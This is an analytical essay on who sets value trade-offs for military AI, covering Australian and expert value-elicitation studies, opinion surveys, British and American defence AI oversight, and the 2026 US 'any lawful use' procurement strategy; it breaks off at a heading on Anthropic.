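For *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (2023), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues first gathered options for the public to choose from. They interviewed seven people and then held a *group decision room*, an anonymous focus group conducted through computers. Of the 46 people they invited, 17 joined the two-hour online session, most of them engineers, lawyers or ethicists. Participants used the names of fruits or animals and typed on virtual sticky notes, so that rank and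 personality would have less influence.

The participants listed threats to Australia, proposed autonomous systems to counter them and named 51 values. They worked mainly on three systems: drones that plant trees, drones that drop bombs, and a vessel that deals with sea mines. The researchers kept the bombing drone and the vessel to compare an offensive system with a defensive one. For the bombing drone, the group suggested logging its decisions, having it contact a human before attacking and releasing videos for outsiders to review. The researchers wrote some of the other features themselves, and experts checked the features and their costs.

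The group noticed a conflict between human approval and speed, but concluded that the conflict came mainly from distrust of autonomous systems. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because a ship under missile attack may have no time for approval even if its crew fully trusts the software.

Whoever chooses the options has considerable influence over the result. The researchers gave participants a list of example values from earlier publications, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the answers resemble existing lists of principles. They also named citizens of hostile nations among the people such systems affect, but excluded everyone outside Australia, as well as members of the Australian Defence Force, because ethics approval would have taken too long. The final list of features did not include one that calls off a strike when a civilian walks into view, which someone living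 under the drone's flight path might have asked for.

### Designing two systems on a budget

In a *participatory value evaluation*, people choose among options under a limited budget and then explain their choices in writing. The budget forces them to make trade-offs, whereas respondents to an ordinary survey can call every value very important without giving anything up. Economists developed the method to appraise public policies, and the Dutch government has used it on COVID-19 measures and flood protection.

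Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues applied the method to military technology for the first time. Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel completed the survey. The researchers divided them into 42 groups by gender, age and education, and weighted the answers to match each group's share of the population. The weighting corrects for those three traits, but not for other ways in which people who join online panels may differ from the population. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre.

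Participants first answered a general question about technologies that can detect and strike a target. Just over half (54%) supported developing them, 25% opposed it unless the technologies were better at the task than humans, 8% opposed it even then, and 13% didn't know. The researchers describe a third of participants as opposed, but three-quarters of that group would accept the technologies if they outperformed humans.

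The first design task was an autonomous submarine that clears mines. Participants learned that it could detonate a mine by itself if it identified the mine with 99% certainty. They could improve the submarine with four sliders, each with four positions. Extra batteries made it more reliable, extra sonar made it more sensitive, using more parts from Australia and its allies made Australia more self-sufficient, and the last slider increased human control. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

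On human control, 31% left the slider at zero, and 61% chose the smallest step, which required human permission when the submarine was less than 99% certain. Only 6% wanted the submarine always to ask permission, and 1% wanted hourly monitoring as well. About 92% would therefore let it detonate a mine without human permission when it was at least 99% certain.

The second task concerned an autonomous drone that drops bombs. Participants read that it had struck the intended target in 98% of cases. They could add any of seven features, within a budget.

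| Feature of the drone | Share of participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

These shares add up to 193%, so the average participant chose just under two features. If all seven had cost the same, people choosing that many at random would have picked each one about 28% of the time, which is about how often participants chose human-assisted decision making. There was also a sharp division that the average doesn't show.

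### How the researchers found the groups

To find that division, the researchers used *latent class cluster analysis*. It assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups, each with its own probability of making each choice. A program searches for the groups and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. More groups always fit the data better, so the researchers compared models with the Bayesian Information Criterion:

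**BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)**

Here *L* is the likelihood of the answers under the model, *n* the number of participants and *k* the number of quantities the model has to estimate. The first term penalises complexity, and the model with the lowest total is preferred. For the submarine, the total was 14,833 with four groups, 15,017 with three and 14,899 with five. For the drone, the total was lowest with three groups.

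The next table gives each submarine group's average slider position, from 0% (no increase) to 100% (the maximum). The last column shows how many supported autonomous systems in the general question.

| Share of participants | Reliability | Human control | Sensitivity | Australian and allied parts | Support autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 30% | 27% | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| 15% | 69% | 8% | 38% | 28% | 65% |
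| 8% | 16% | 71% | 17% | 18% | 33% |
| 9% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 44% |

The largest group wanted a little of everything. Two smaller groups wanted opposite things, one more batteries and the other more human control. Members of the last group barely moved any slider, perhaps because they had technical trouble or did not take the survey seriously. They probably account for as many as nine percentage points of the headline result, in which 31% of respondents were recorded as choosing no human control.

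For the drone, participants fell into three groups. In the largest (58%), batteries and video were the most popular choices and nobody chose human-assisted decisions. In the second (23%), everyone chose emergency communication and 42% also chose human-assisted decisions. In the third (19%), 99% chose human-assisted decisions. Yet 46% of this third group had supported autonomous systems in the general question, so people can support the technology and still want a human involved. Age, gender, education and region did not significantly predict which group a person belonged to in either task.

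The groups summarise patterns of choice, and a different set of options could have produced different groups, so they don't prove that Australia contains three or four distinct kinds of citizen.

### Reading the choices

Many Australian participants wrote that a human was necessary when a drone carried bombs over places where people live, but less so for a machine deep underwater. One wanted to be sure that the target "isn't a party boat or something". Yet 69% added at least some human control to the submarine, while only 28% added any to the drone. The two tasks offered different choices, since participants could add a small amount of control to the submarine but had to choose all or nothing for the drone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly.

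The explanations also show that people can choose a feature for reasons its designers did not intend. The researchers included video to represent accountability, but many participants wanted it for checking facts or improving the drone. Some chose emergency communication because phones fail during bushfires. If a ministry used the 39% to weight a value in bombing missions, it would be including choices people made with bushfires in mind.

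The accuracy figures probably made participants less likely to want human control. A participant who believed the 98% had little reason to want a human check that could prevent only the remaining errors. The figure is also ambiguous, because a drone can hit its intended target accurately even if that target is the wrong one. The researchers gave everyone the same figures, so we can't tell from the results how many people would want human control over a drone that was right 90% of the time.

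The choices also depend on prices. If human assistance had cost half as much, more people might have bought it without valuing it any more highly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say the trade-offs revealed participants' "hierarchy of values", but choices at one set of prices reveal less than that. To estimate weights, researchers would have to vary the prices and see when people changed their choices. Still, the exercise has people compare specific improvements, as swing weighting does.

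Even then, the method could not show whether respondents give a value heavy weight or treat it as a constraint that nothing can outweigh. Someone who thinks no machine may ever bomb without human approval would choose the same feature as someone who merely likes approval best. By offering human control as a feature that respondents can decline, the survey treats it as optional.

Within these limits, the study supports the fourth premise of the public-mandate argument. Participants often cared about things that are not separate items on the official lists, such as getting the system back after a mission. They also tended to value human control as a way to prevent mistakes, whereas the researchers had presented it as a value in itself.

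### Experts who rank, discuss and rank again

Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, asked specialists instead. They invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online panels. Three were military personnel, and the civilians included researchers, policymakers and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Twelve of the 14 produced usable results.

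In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. Before the session, participants listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses. They then identified the values at stake in each one, discussed them with a facilitator and ranked the responses again. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its rank.

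| What the aircraft does | Rank before discussion | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies the people by face with 99% confidence and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises weapons and attacks by itself | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies the people by face with 99% confidence and attacks by itself | 5 | 4 |
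| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the evidence is thin. Two neighbouring options swapped places among 12 people, most of whom said they had not meant to change their order. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, so the change could be chance. Both rankings put every response that left the attack to a human above both automatic attacks, which is a more stable finding. Unlike the Australians, the experts did not have to give up batteries or video to get human approval, although they listed a late response to the threat as a disadvantage.

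The discussion was more informative than the scores. A computer-vision expert considered 99% confidence too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise took the same figure as a sign of reliability. Another participant objected to facial recognition on privacy grounds. Experts noticed that the researchers' list of values left out distinction, necessity and precaution, which the law of armed conflict requires. Panels like these are useful for finding gaps in a specification and figures that people will misread, but they are far too small to determine how much weight a value should get. Verdiesen and Dignum also expect that non-experts might rank the options differently. The discussions did not bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a shared view of the arguments, although participants gained some insight into one another's positions.

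### What opinion surveys add

Ordinary surveys reach more people, but their results vary a lot with the question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2015 Open Roboethics Institute poll in which 71% preferred that their country use remotely operated weapons over autonomous ones, and a 2024 survey in Japan that found no significant preference between the two. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if respondents believed another country was building them.

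*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has the broadest coverage, with a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale (4) only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

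Belief in the general benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support for military AI (standardised coefficient 0.63). Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support across the six uses together (−0.02), but it was clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (−0.17). Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so a ministry that surveys its own public will find most of the disagreement there.

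Experiments show what can change these opinions. *Algorithmic Aversion?* finds that Americans' attitudes depend significantly on whether they believe autonomous weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, find that moral conviction is common but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These findings strengthen the suspicion that the accuracy figures in the Australian study influenced its results.

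Scholars disagree about whether such experiments measure the public conscience. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter objected that an experiment by Michael Horowitz led people to think only about usefulness. In her view, it measured when people abandon their moral concerns rather than what those concerns are. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that her survey had been the starting point for his work. A government can still use the experiment to see how opinion might shift in a crisis. But Carpenter's objection is a strong argument against using such results to set a standard, because designers cannot build to a weight that changes with every reported threat.

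### May a majority set the price of other people's safety?

Suppose a ministry surveys its citizens about the vehicle finder, and 70% prefer the setting that catches more military vehicles but flags more civilian ones. Such a majority would be reason enough for some choices, such as making more parts at home, because citizens pay for those parts and can change their minds at the next election. But the drivers whose vehicles the software flags had no part in the survey and can't vote the ministry out.

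A defender of the survey can answer that the drivers did not choose the engineers or officials either, and that citizens at least have some claim to direct their own army. This is a good reason not to leave the threshold to an engineer, but it doesn't give the majority authority over the drivers, who haven't consented to the voters' authority either. The ministry still owes the drivers a justification that does not depend on the result of a foreign poll.

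Researchers could ask people to choose the threshold twice, first as a soldier in the convoy and then as a driver on the road, to see whether their answers differ. The Open Roboethics Institute did something similar when it asked which kind of weapon people would rather be attacked by, and 60% chose the remotely operated kind. A threshold that people accept from both positions is easier to defend than one they would choose only for others. Researchers would still need to ask actual drivers, not only people imagining themselves in that position.

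Citizens may also want more protection for civilians than the law demands. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an American experiment in which respondents favoured strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when these were less likely to succeed. This preference does not wrong foreign civilians, so a majority has a better claim to tighten a limit than to loosen one. But a tighter limit may expose soldiers to more danger, and they have rights too. Voters also cannot assume that soldiers want more autonomous weapons. Good Authority reports a US survey in which service members and veterans opposed such weapons even more than civilians did. Before a ministry cites public support for a threshold, it should therefore ask the soldiers it would affect and people who have lived through a foreign army's operations.

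## Who may set and change the balance inside defence ministries

Surveys and ethics boards can inform a decision about the vehicle finder, but someone in the ministry has to make it. The decision involves four kinds of authority, which different people can hold.

| Authority | Example | Who holds it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the principles | Requiring AI to be reliable and its users to understand it | The Ministry of Defence, whose Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics |
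| Balancing them in a project | Choosing setting B, which flags fewer civilian vehicles than setting A but misses more military ones | The project team |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Approving setting B although it wrongly flags 9 of 900 civilian vehicles | An official whose seniority depends on the risk |
| Changing settings in use | Switching to setting A in the field | The ministry's AI directive names nobody |

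A later decision can cancel an earlier one. A senior official may approve the software at setting B after months of analysis, and an operator may then switch it to setting A in seconds.

### Writing and revising the principles

Whoever writes the principles affects every project at once. The Secretary of Defense adopted the American list by memorandum, and a later secretary can change how staff apply it with another memorandum. The January 2026 strategy ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to "ensure all existing AI policy guidance at the Department aligns" with it, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

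The British ministry developed its list of principles with help from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. In March 2021 members discussed how the principles might limit the ministry's freedom of action, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). They asked whether this would lead to systems that can act at different levels of autonomy in different contexts. Whoever selects the level when such a system is used would then set part of the balance.

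Officials can also shift the balance without rewriting any of the five principles. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 officials told the panel they wanted to refresh the ministry's AI policy while reaffirming its commitment to ethical principles. Panel members advised them to focus on the ethical risks of *not* using AI, without losing sight of problems such as people trusting machines too readily. If that advice becomes policy, a team that hesitates over a system will have to justify its delay more fully.

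### A British project from first assessment to approval

The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable AI systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system performs a task rather than on the task itself, so one system for finding vehicles could comply while another did not. Each project team therefore has to balance the principles for its own system, and also consider military requirements and operational effectiveness.

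The team must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess its impact on each group. If an AI component carries a major risk or worse, staff should also record why they prefer it to existing technology and get agreement from the right level of management.

An ethical risk assessment is compulsory at the start, and again whenever a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* of September 2024 describe a toolkit for this, designed by Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Teams begin with a quick assessment of benefits, risks and possible remedies, using a five-question template, question sheets on each principle and a library of use cases. If the risk is medium or higher, they bring in specialists and stakeholders. High and very high risks need more senior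 approval, with support from ethics experts. Teams log the risks, the remedies and the benefits they hope to achieve.

The overall rating combines the impact of a possible harm with its likelihood, and it determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary (one of the ministry's most senior civil servants), or ministers by exception |
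| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example through the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of defence that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A low-cost project can reach ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. AI that applies physical force gets "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses, but these projects do not go to ministers automatically. Teams refer them to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when their ethical risk rating requires ownership at the top of the department.

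The ministry's terms do not quite match. The directive has five ratings from minor to critical, yet it tells Senior Responsible Owners to report "medium or high risk" projects to another official. The toolkit adds "very high". Dstl designed the toolkit to fit the approval levels, but a team unsure whether "medium" means moderate or major may send its project to the wrong place.

More importantly, the rating measures *residual* risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the vehicle finder will propose targets at setting B, and an analyst who checks every flag catches eight of the nine civilian vehicles flagged by mistake. The team might rate the risk from the one remaining error as moderate, though it would have rated the risk from nine as severe. Because of the analyst's check, somebody much more junior than the second permanent secretary would then make the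 decision.

This gives teams a good reason to add safeguards, but if the unit later drops the check, it will be running a severe risk that nobody senior enough has accepted. Teams also have a reason to be optimistic about how well the safeguards work, and an independent assessor could correct that optimism. The ministry recommends independent ethics assurance and an ethics manager for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, but doesn't require either. The ethics manager may also be the project's safety or quality manager, if competent and independent enough.

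### Senior officers and the advisory panel

Each main organisation in British defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The September 2024 minutes list 18 officers, and the UK Ministry of Defence's October 2025 report lists 17 organisations that have one, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes and training, and a way for staff to pass concerns upwards. Every organisation must also give the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

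The officers oversee the balancing of values but usually don't do it themselves. Under the directive, they must ensure that teams identify and manage the risks of trading ethics against operational effectiveness. In the 2025 report, the ministry calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical" and says that local staff manage most risks and escalate the more significant ones.

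That description fits poorly with the directive's handover rule, which requires the receiving organisation's officer to accept the risk of using the system. Accepting a risk is a decision, not just a way of helping others to decide. If a strike went wrong, an investigator could use the directive to blame the officer, who could cite the report in defence.

The 2025 report contains some evidence of progress. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built the directive into their existing checks. But the ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage", and the most significant challenge in all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The report is also a self-assessment. It gives no count of projects at each risk level and no example of a project that an officer stopped or changed, so it doesn't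 show whether the approval process alters designs.

The advisory panel has no part in approving projects, and the Ministry of Defence states that it has no decision-making authority and is not a formal board. Its members include Taddeo, people from industry, and Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. In August 2023 Drone Wars UK criticised the ministry in *Military AI* (2023) for refusing to publish the panel's minutes, and released papers it had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The next month the ministry told the panel that it wanted to publish the minutes itself, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), and it has since done so routinely.

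The minutes record many comments but rarely what the ministry did about them. One likely result of the comments is the risk toolkit, which followed panel discussions about strengthening the ministry's risk assessments. When Dstl presented the toolkit, the discussion turned to who would be responsible for updating the risk logs. This matters in practice because a log that belongs to a whole team can go out of date without anyone having neglected a duty.

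According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025), some senior officers observed the panel's meeting to improve their knowledge of AI. The panel did not meet again until December, when members asked for more frequent meetings and suggested publishing case studies that show who, besides the senior officers, makes decisions. By then, a reorganisation of the ministry had left the panel's future chair unconfirmed.

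Until the reorganisation, the second permanent secretary chaired the panel, received the annual statements and approved the most serious risks. Criticism therefore reached someone who could act on it, but the panel was also advising the official whose approvals it might want to criticise.

### Central guidance and local execution in the United States

The American department is more decentralised. Its components (the armed services, agencies and commands) carry out guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in what GAO describes as a "federated" approach. In 2022 the department divided the work into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and training, and assigned each to an organisation. One of the first it completed was to have every component name a lead for responsible AI. By April 2026, 29 were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven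 Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Local execution works best when everyone uses words the same way. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* argues that the five American principles are not enough to guide work from development to operations, and that standardising definitions is a basic task. Without shared definitions, the Army and the Navy could give "traceable" meanings as different as those in the American and Canberra lists, and both report success.

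The department had a working council where components could resolve such problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's October review at length, reports that four components had problems in those months that collaboration could have eased. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to learn from other components while building their own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it still had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet when GAO reported.

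The central office is also short of staff. A 2023 memorandum set out ten posts for responsible AI, including an ethicist. The office had filled only three, and officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest while it was restructuring.

In August 2025 the department had moved the office, which until then reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the department's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, replied that the office could now move faster and concentrate on delivering capability. Both may be right, since an office can deliver software faster while losing influence over how others use it. According to AFCEA, the department also gave the office oversight of the Maven Smart System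 in spring 2026 and planned to extend the system to more services. Officials responsible for extending a system may be reluctant to find fault with it.

### GAO's ten projects

To learn how components apply the guidance, GAO surveyed ten of them between June and August 2025. They included the Army, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and each answered questions about one use of AI. With later information up to March 2026, GAO found that:

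- nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so
- seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, to varying degrees
- six had identified operational risks in the selected project, and four had not
- seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know
- four said that no requirement for the project matched the department's responsible AI tenets, the six priorities it adopted in 2021.

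The last result is the clearest sign of a gap between guidance and practice. It fits the admission Eisner reported that projects don't always follow the guidelines closely. Engineers on a project without matching requirements may have tested for reliability under another name, so the project isn't necessarily dangerous. But an official who has to accept the remaining risk would find it harder to tell whether the project had met the department's aims. The unfavourable answers are more credible than the favourable ones, since respondents had little reason to make their own component look worse.

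GAO warned against generalising from the ten projects to all the department's uses of AI. Officials thought that the reported total of 378 was probably too low, so the department cannot be sure how many systems its guidance should cover. A Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team using such a model may have to accept whatever balance the supplier has chosen.

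GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing needs, and the department agreed by email. The department may not act soon, though. When GAO earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, the department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but it had provided nothing further by September 2025.

### The case for professional judgement

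Both countries leave many trade-offs to people close to the project, who know things that a central office does not, such as how often farm trucks use the road, how badly the convoy needs a warning and whether an analyst will take a second look. Local decisions are also faster, which is partly why the British ministry manages risks at "the lowest appropriate level". Superiors can also ask these people to defend their judgements, and they have no fixed rule to blame.

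The law of armed conflict already relies on judgement of this kind. Lawyers usually assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A ministry could similarly ask whether a competent and conscientious team, knowing what the design team knew, could have chosen the same balance.

Such a test allows some disagreement but does not approve every choice. In open country, where setting A produces 1.8 extra false flags for each extra detection, reasonable officers could choose either setting if the software only alerts analysts. In the town, where setting A produces about 20, a team that kept it for software that proposes strikes would find it very hard to pass the test.

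Taddeo and colleagues' objection to ethics devolution applies here, especially their concern that individual staff lack expertise. Britain's shortage of qualified people and the seven empty posts in Washington suggest that many teams have few experts to consult.

Critics can add that reasonableness excludes too little. In the study of proportionality described earlier, experts did not converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. If competent people differ that much, a wide range of thresholds will count as reasonable. The standard can also weaken as common practice does. If every unit gives its analysts only a few seconds per flag, a reviewer who asks what competent officers normally do will find that a few seconds is normal.

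Fixed rules do not avoid these problems, because somebody has to choose the rule, usually knowing less about the case. The objections are stronger when nobody can examine the judgement. To apply a reasonableness test, a reviewer needs a written account of what the team knew, which settings it rejected and why. Without one, the reviewer cannot tell whether the team weighed the danger to civilian cars or forgot about it. The reviewer should also come from outside the project and compare several teams, since a bad habit they all share is hard to see from inside any one team.

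### Changing a threshold, an approval step or an area limit

Suppose a unit receives the vehicle finder at setting B, with an analyst's check and approval for use in open country. Once the unit comes under attack, it may want to change the setting, the check and where it can use the finder. The British directive has rules relevant to each change.

| Change | What the directive says | What it leaves open |
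|---|---|---|
| Switching to setting A | Staff must monitor performance. If the ministry intends to modify the AI, a process must exist to keep its behaviour acceptable | Whether a new threshold counts as a modification, and who may choose it |
| Dropping the analyst's check | A material change that affects the risk requires a new assessment. An expert should check outputs that support risky decisions | What counts as material |
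| Flying over the town | Staff must define the approved conditions and monitor whether the system stays within them. A new context of use requires a fresh look at human control and accountability | Who may extend the approved conditions in an emergency |

Because its systems vary so much, the ministry lets each organisation define most roles. A unit's own orders may well name who can make each change, but if they don't, whoever has access to the settings decides in practice.

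Moving the threshold in either direction makes some people safer and puts others at greater risk, so it may not be safe to let operators change it whenever they want the software to be more cautious. Switching from A to B protects civilian drivers but leaves more military vehicles undetected, any of which might attack the convoy. The official who accepts the risk could instead approve a range in advance and name the person who may choose a setting within it. For example, the local commander might be free to choose either setting in open country but need the official's consent to use setting A in the town.

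A unit can also change the balance without altering a setting. Suppose ten analysts check 600 flags an hour, spending a minute on each. If the unit moves eight of them to other work, the remaining two have 12 seconds per flag. An analyst still checks every flag, as the approval requires, but the two may now miss six of nine civilian vehicles flagged by mistake, instead of one. The officer who reassigned the analysts may never have seen the risk assessment. The approval should therefore set a minimum time for each check, and a unit that can't meet it should have to report this as it would report a change to the software.

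Time matters because a mistaken recommendation does harm only if a person acts on it. Alex Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, made this point to the British panel in December 2025. He concluded that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. In the discussion that followed, the panel heard that AI used before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions. For instance, a planning tool that chooses which roads the drone will film affects who can become a target.

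Allies can change the balance too. Before British forces use foreign AI, the senior officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner would use it in line with that policy. The second rule is understandably weaker, because the ministry cannot command another country's army, but it means that a partner could receive the vehicle finder at setting B and run it at setting A.

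Investigators can trace such changes only if someone has recorded them. Senior British leaders must keep evidence of their decisions about ethical risk, and staff must keep the data behind an AI system under formal version control. Neither rule clearly covers an operator's change to a threshold. The December 2025 discussion called traceability a key concept and suggested that future doctrine could look at how forces track the many small actions that AI informs, and how people checked the AI's output, so the ministry had probably not settled the matter by then.

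The software could keep much of this record by logging every change to the threshold, the area or the approval step, with the time, the old and new values and the person responsible. The unit would need to add only its staffing. An investigator could then tell whether the team's original balance or a change in the field had put a civilian car at risk. A ministry that needs secrecy can keep such a log without publishing it. An officer who has no time to explain a change under fire can do so the next day. If a commander makes the same "emergency" change every morning for a month, the official who accepted the original risk will see this in the log and can approve the new setting or forbid it.

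## Governments, suppliers and the claim that lawful use is enough

An official who approves the vehicle finder can set its threshold and limit where it flies, but the company that built the software may want limits of its own. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, ordered his staff to stop accepting such limits from suppliers.

### What the January strategy changed

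Hegseth's order is part of a six-page strategy memorandum. One paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", deals with responsible AI. In it, the US Department of War demands that models be objective and that suppliers' usage policies not restrict lawful military applications. Neither demand is among the five principles of 2020.

Objectivity here means the absence of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Hegseth gave the department's AI chief 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for it as a primary procurement criterion. The aim is sensible for factual questions. An analyst who asks how many trucks crossed a bridge needs the true number, whatever the supplier's politics, and testers can check a model on questions whose answers they know. But suppliers tune their chatbots to prefer some answers and decline some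 requests, and the memorandum doesn't define ideology, so whoever writes the benchmark will decide which values count as bias. If a model warns that a planned strike looks disproportionate, one official may call the warning good legal advice and another ideology.

To deal with usage policies, Hegseth ordered the department to put standard "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. That deadline passed on 8 July. The wording lets the department use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the supplier.

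A monthly Barrier Removal Board may also waive the department's own "non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. The barriers Hegseth wants removed include rules on testing and certification as well as on contracts and data sharing. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called the group a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks.

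| Source of a limit | Example | Effect of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage policy | A ban on use in autonomous weapons | The "any lawful use" term removes it |
| Department policy | The 2020 principles | The AI chief must bring AI guidance into line with the strategy, and the board may waive requirements |
| Statute | A law on surveillance | None |
| International law | The rule of distinction | None, because a department cannot release its country from international obligations |

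The memorandum doesn't exempt ethical principles or the directive on autonomous weapons from the board's power. The board exists to speed up software approvals and may never use that power on either of them, but a project team can no longer treat them as fixed.

Hegseth also settled one trade-off for every project, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people intend it to do. His judgement may well be right for an office assistant, but it is much harder to defend for software that proposes targets, because a poorly aligned model can get the wrong people killed.

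### The argument from democratic authority

Behind the strategy is a view about who should decide. Hegseth wrote in February that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Spelled out, the argument runs:

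1. Whoever decides how a state uses force should answer to its citizens.
2. Elected governments answer to citizens through elections, legislatures and courts, and suppliers do not.
3. The law already states the limits on force that the citizens' representatives have agreed.
4. Within those limits, the government should therefore decide how to use force.
5. A supplier's restriction or an extra ethical rule takes some of those decisions away from the government.
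6. Neither should therefore narrow lawful use.

The first two premises are strong. The fifth combines restrictions imposed by suppliers with those the government adopts for itself. A supplier that forbids a use is an outsider restricting the government, whereas a secretary who adopts an ethical principle is part of the government and can repeal it. Commanders routinely restrict themselves in this way, through rules of engagement that forbid attacks the law would allow. The department therefore remains free to adopt or drop its own ethical rules, but the argument is no reason to drop them.

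The third premise has more serious problems, because technology can change faster than the law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Following one driver around a city for a month once took a team of officers, so cost limited how many people an agency could follow, whatever the law permitted. Software that combines records from thousands of cameras could follow everyone. Legislators can hardly have agreed to surveillance on that scale if they never considered it possible.

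The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he is right about the law, a contract that bans mass surveillance would not stop the department from doing anything lawful. But that depends on what counts as mass surveillance. An agency might take many steps that are each legal and end up with a record of where everyone has been.

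The law also leaves a lot of discretion. In open country, both settings of the vehicle finder could be lawful, although setting A flags five times as many civilian vehicles as setting B. A defender of the argument can reply that elected governments exist to exercise such discretion. That is a good answer to who should choose, but the officials who choose still need reasons to prefer one lawful setting to the other, and ethical principles are meant to provide those reasons.

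Finally, the user interprets the law, so in practice a contract for any lawful use permits whatever the department's own lawyers consider lawful. A court may never hear about a secret operation, and a supplier that can't see how its customer uses a model can't object. Defenders of the lawful-use standard can point out that the same is true of every rifle and truck an army buys, and that auditors, congressional committees and military courts oversee the army's conduct. These checks are real, but they mostly work after someone has been harmed.

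### The break with Anthropic

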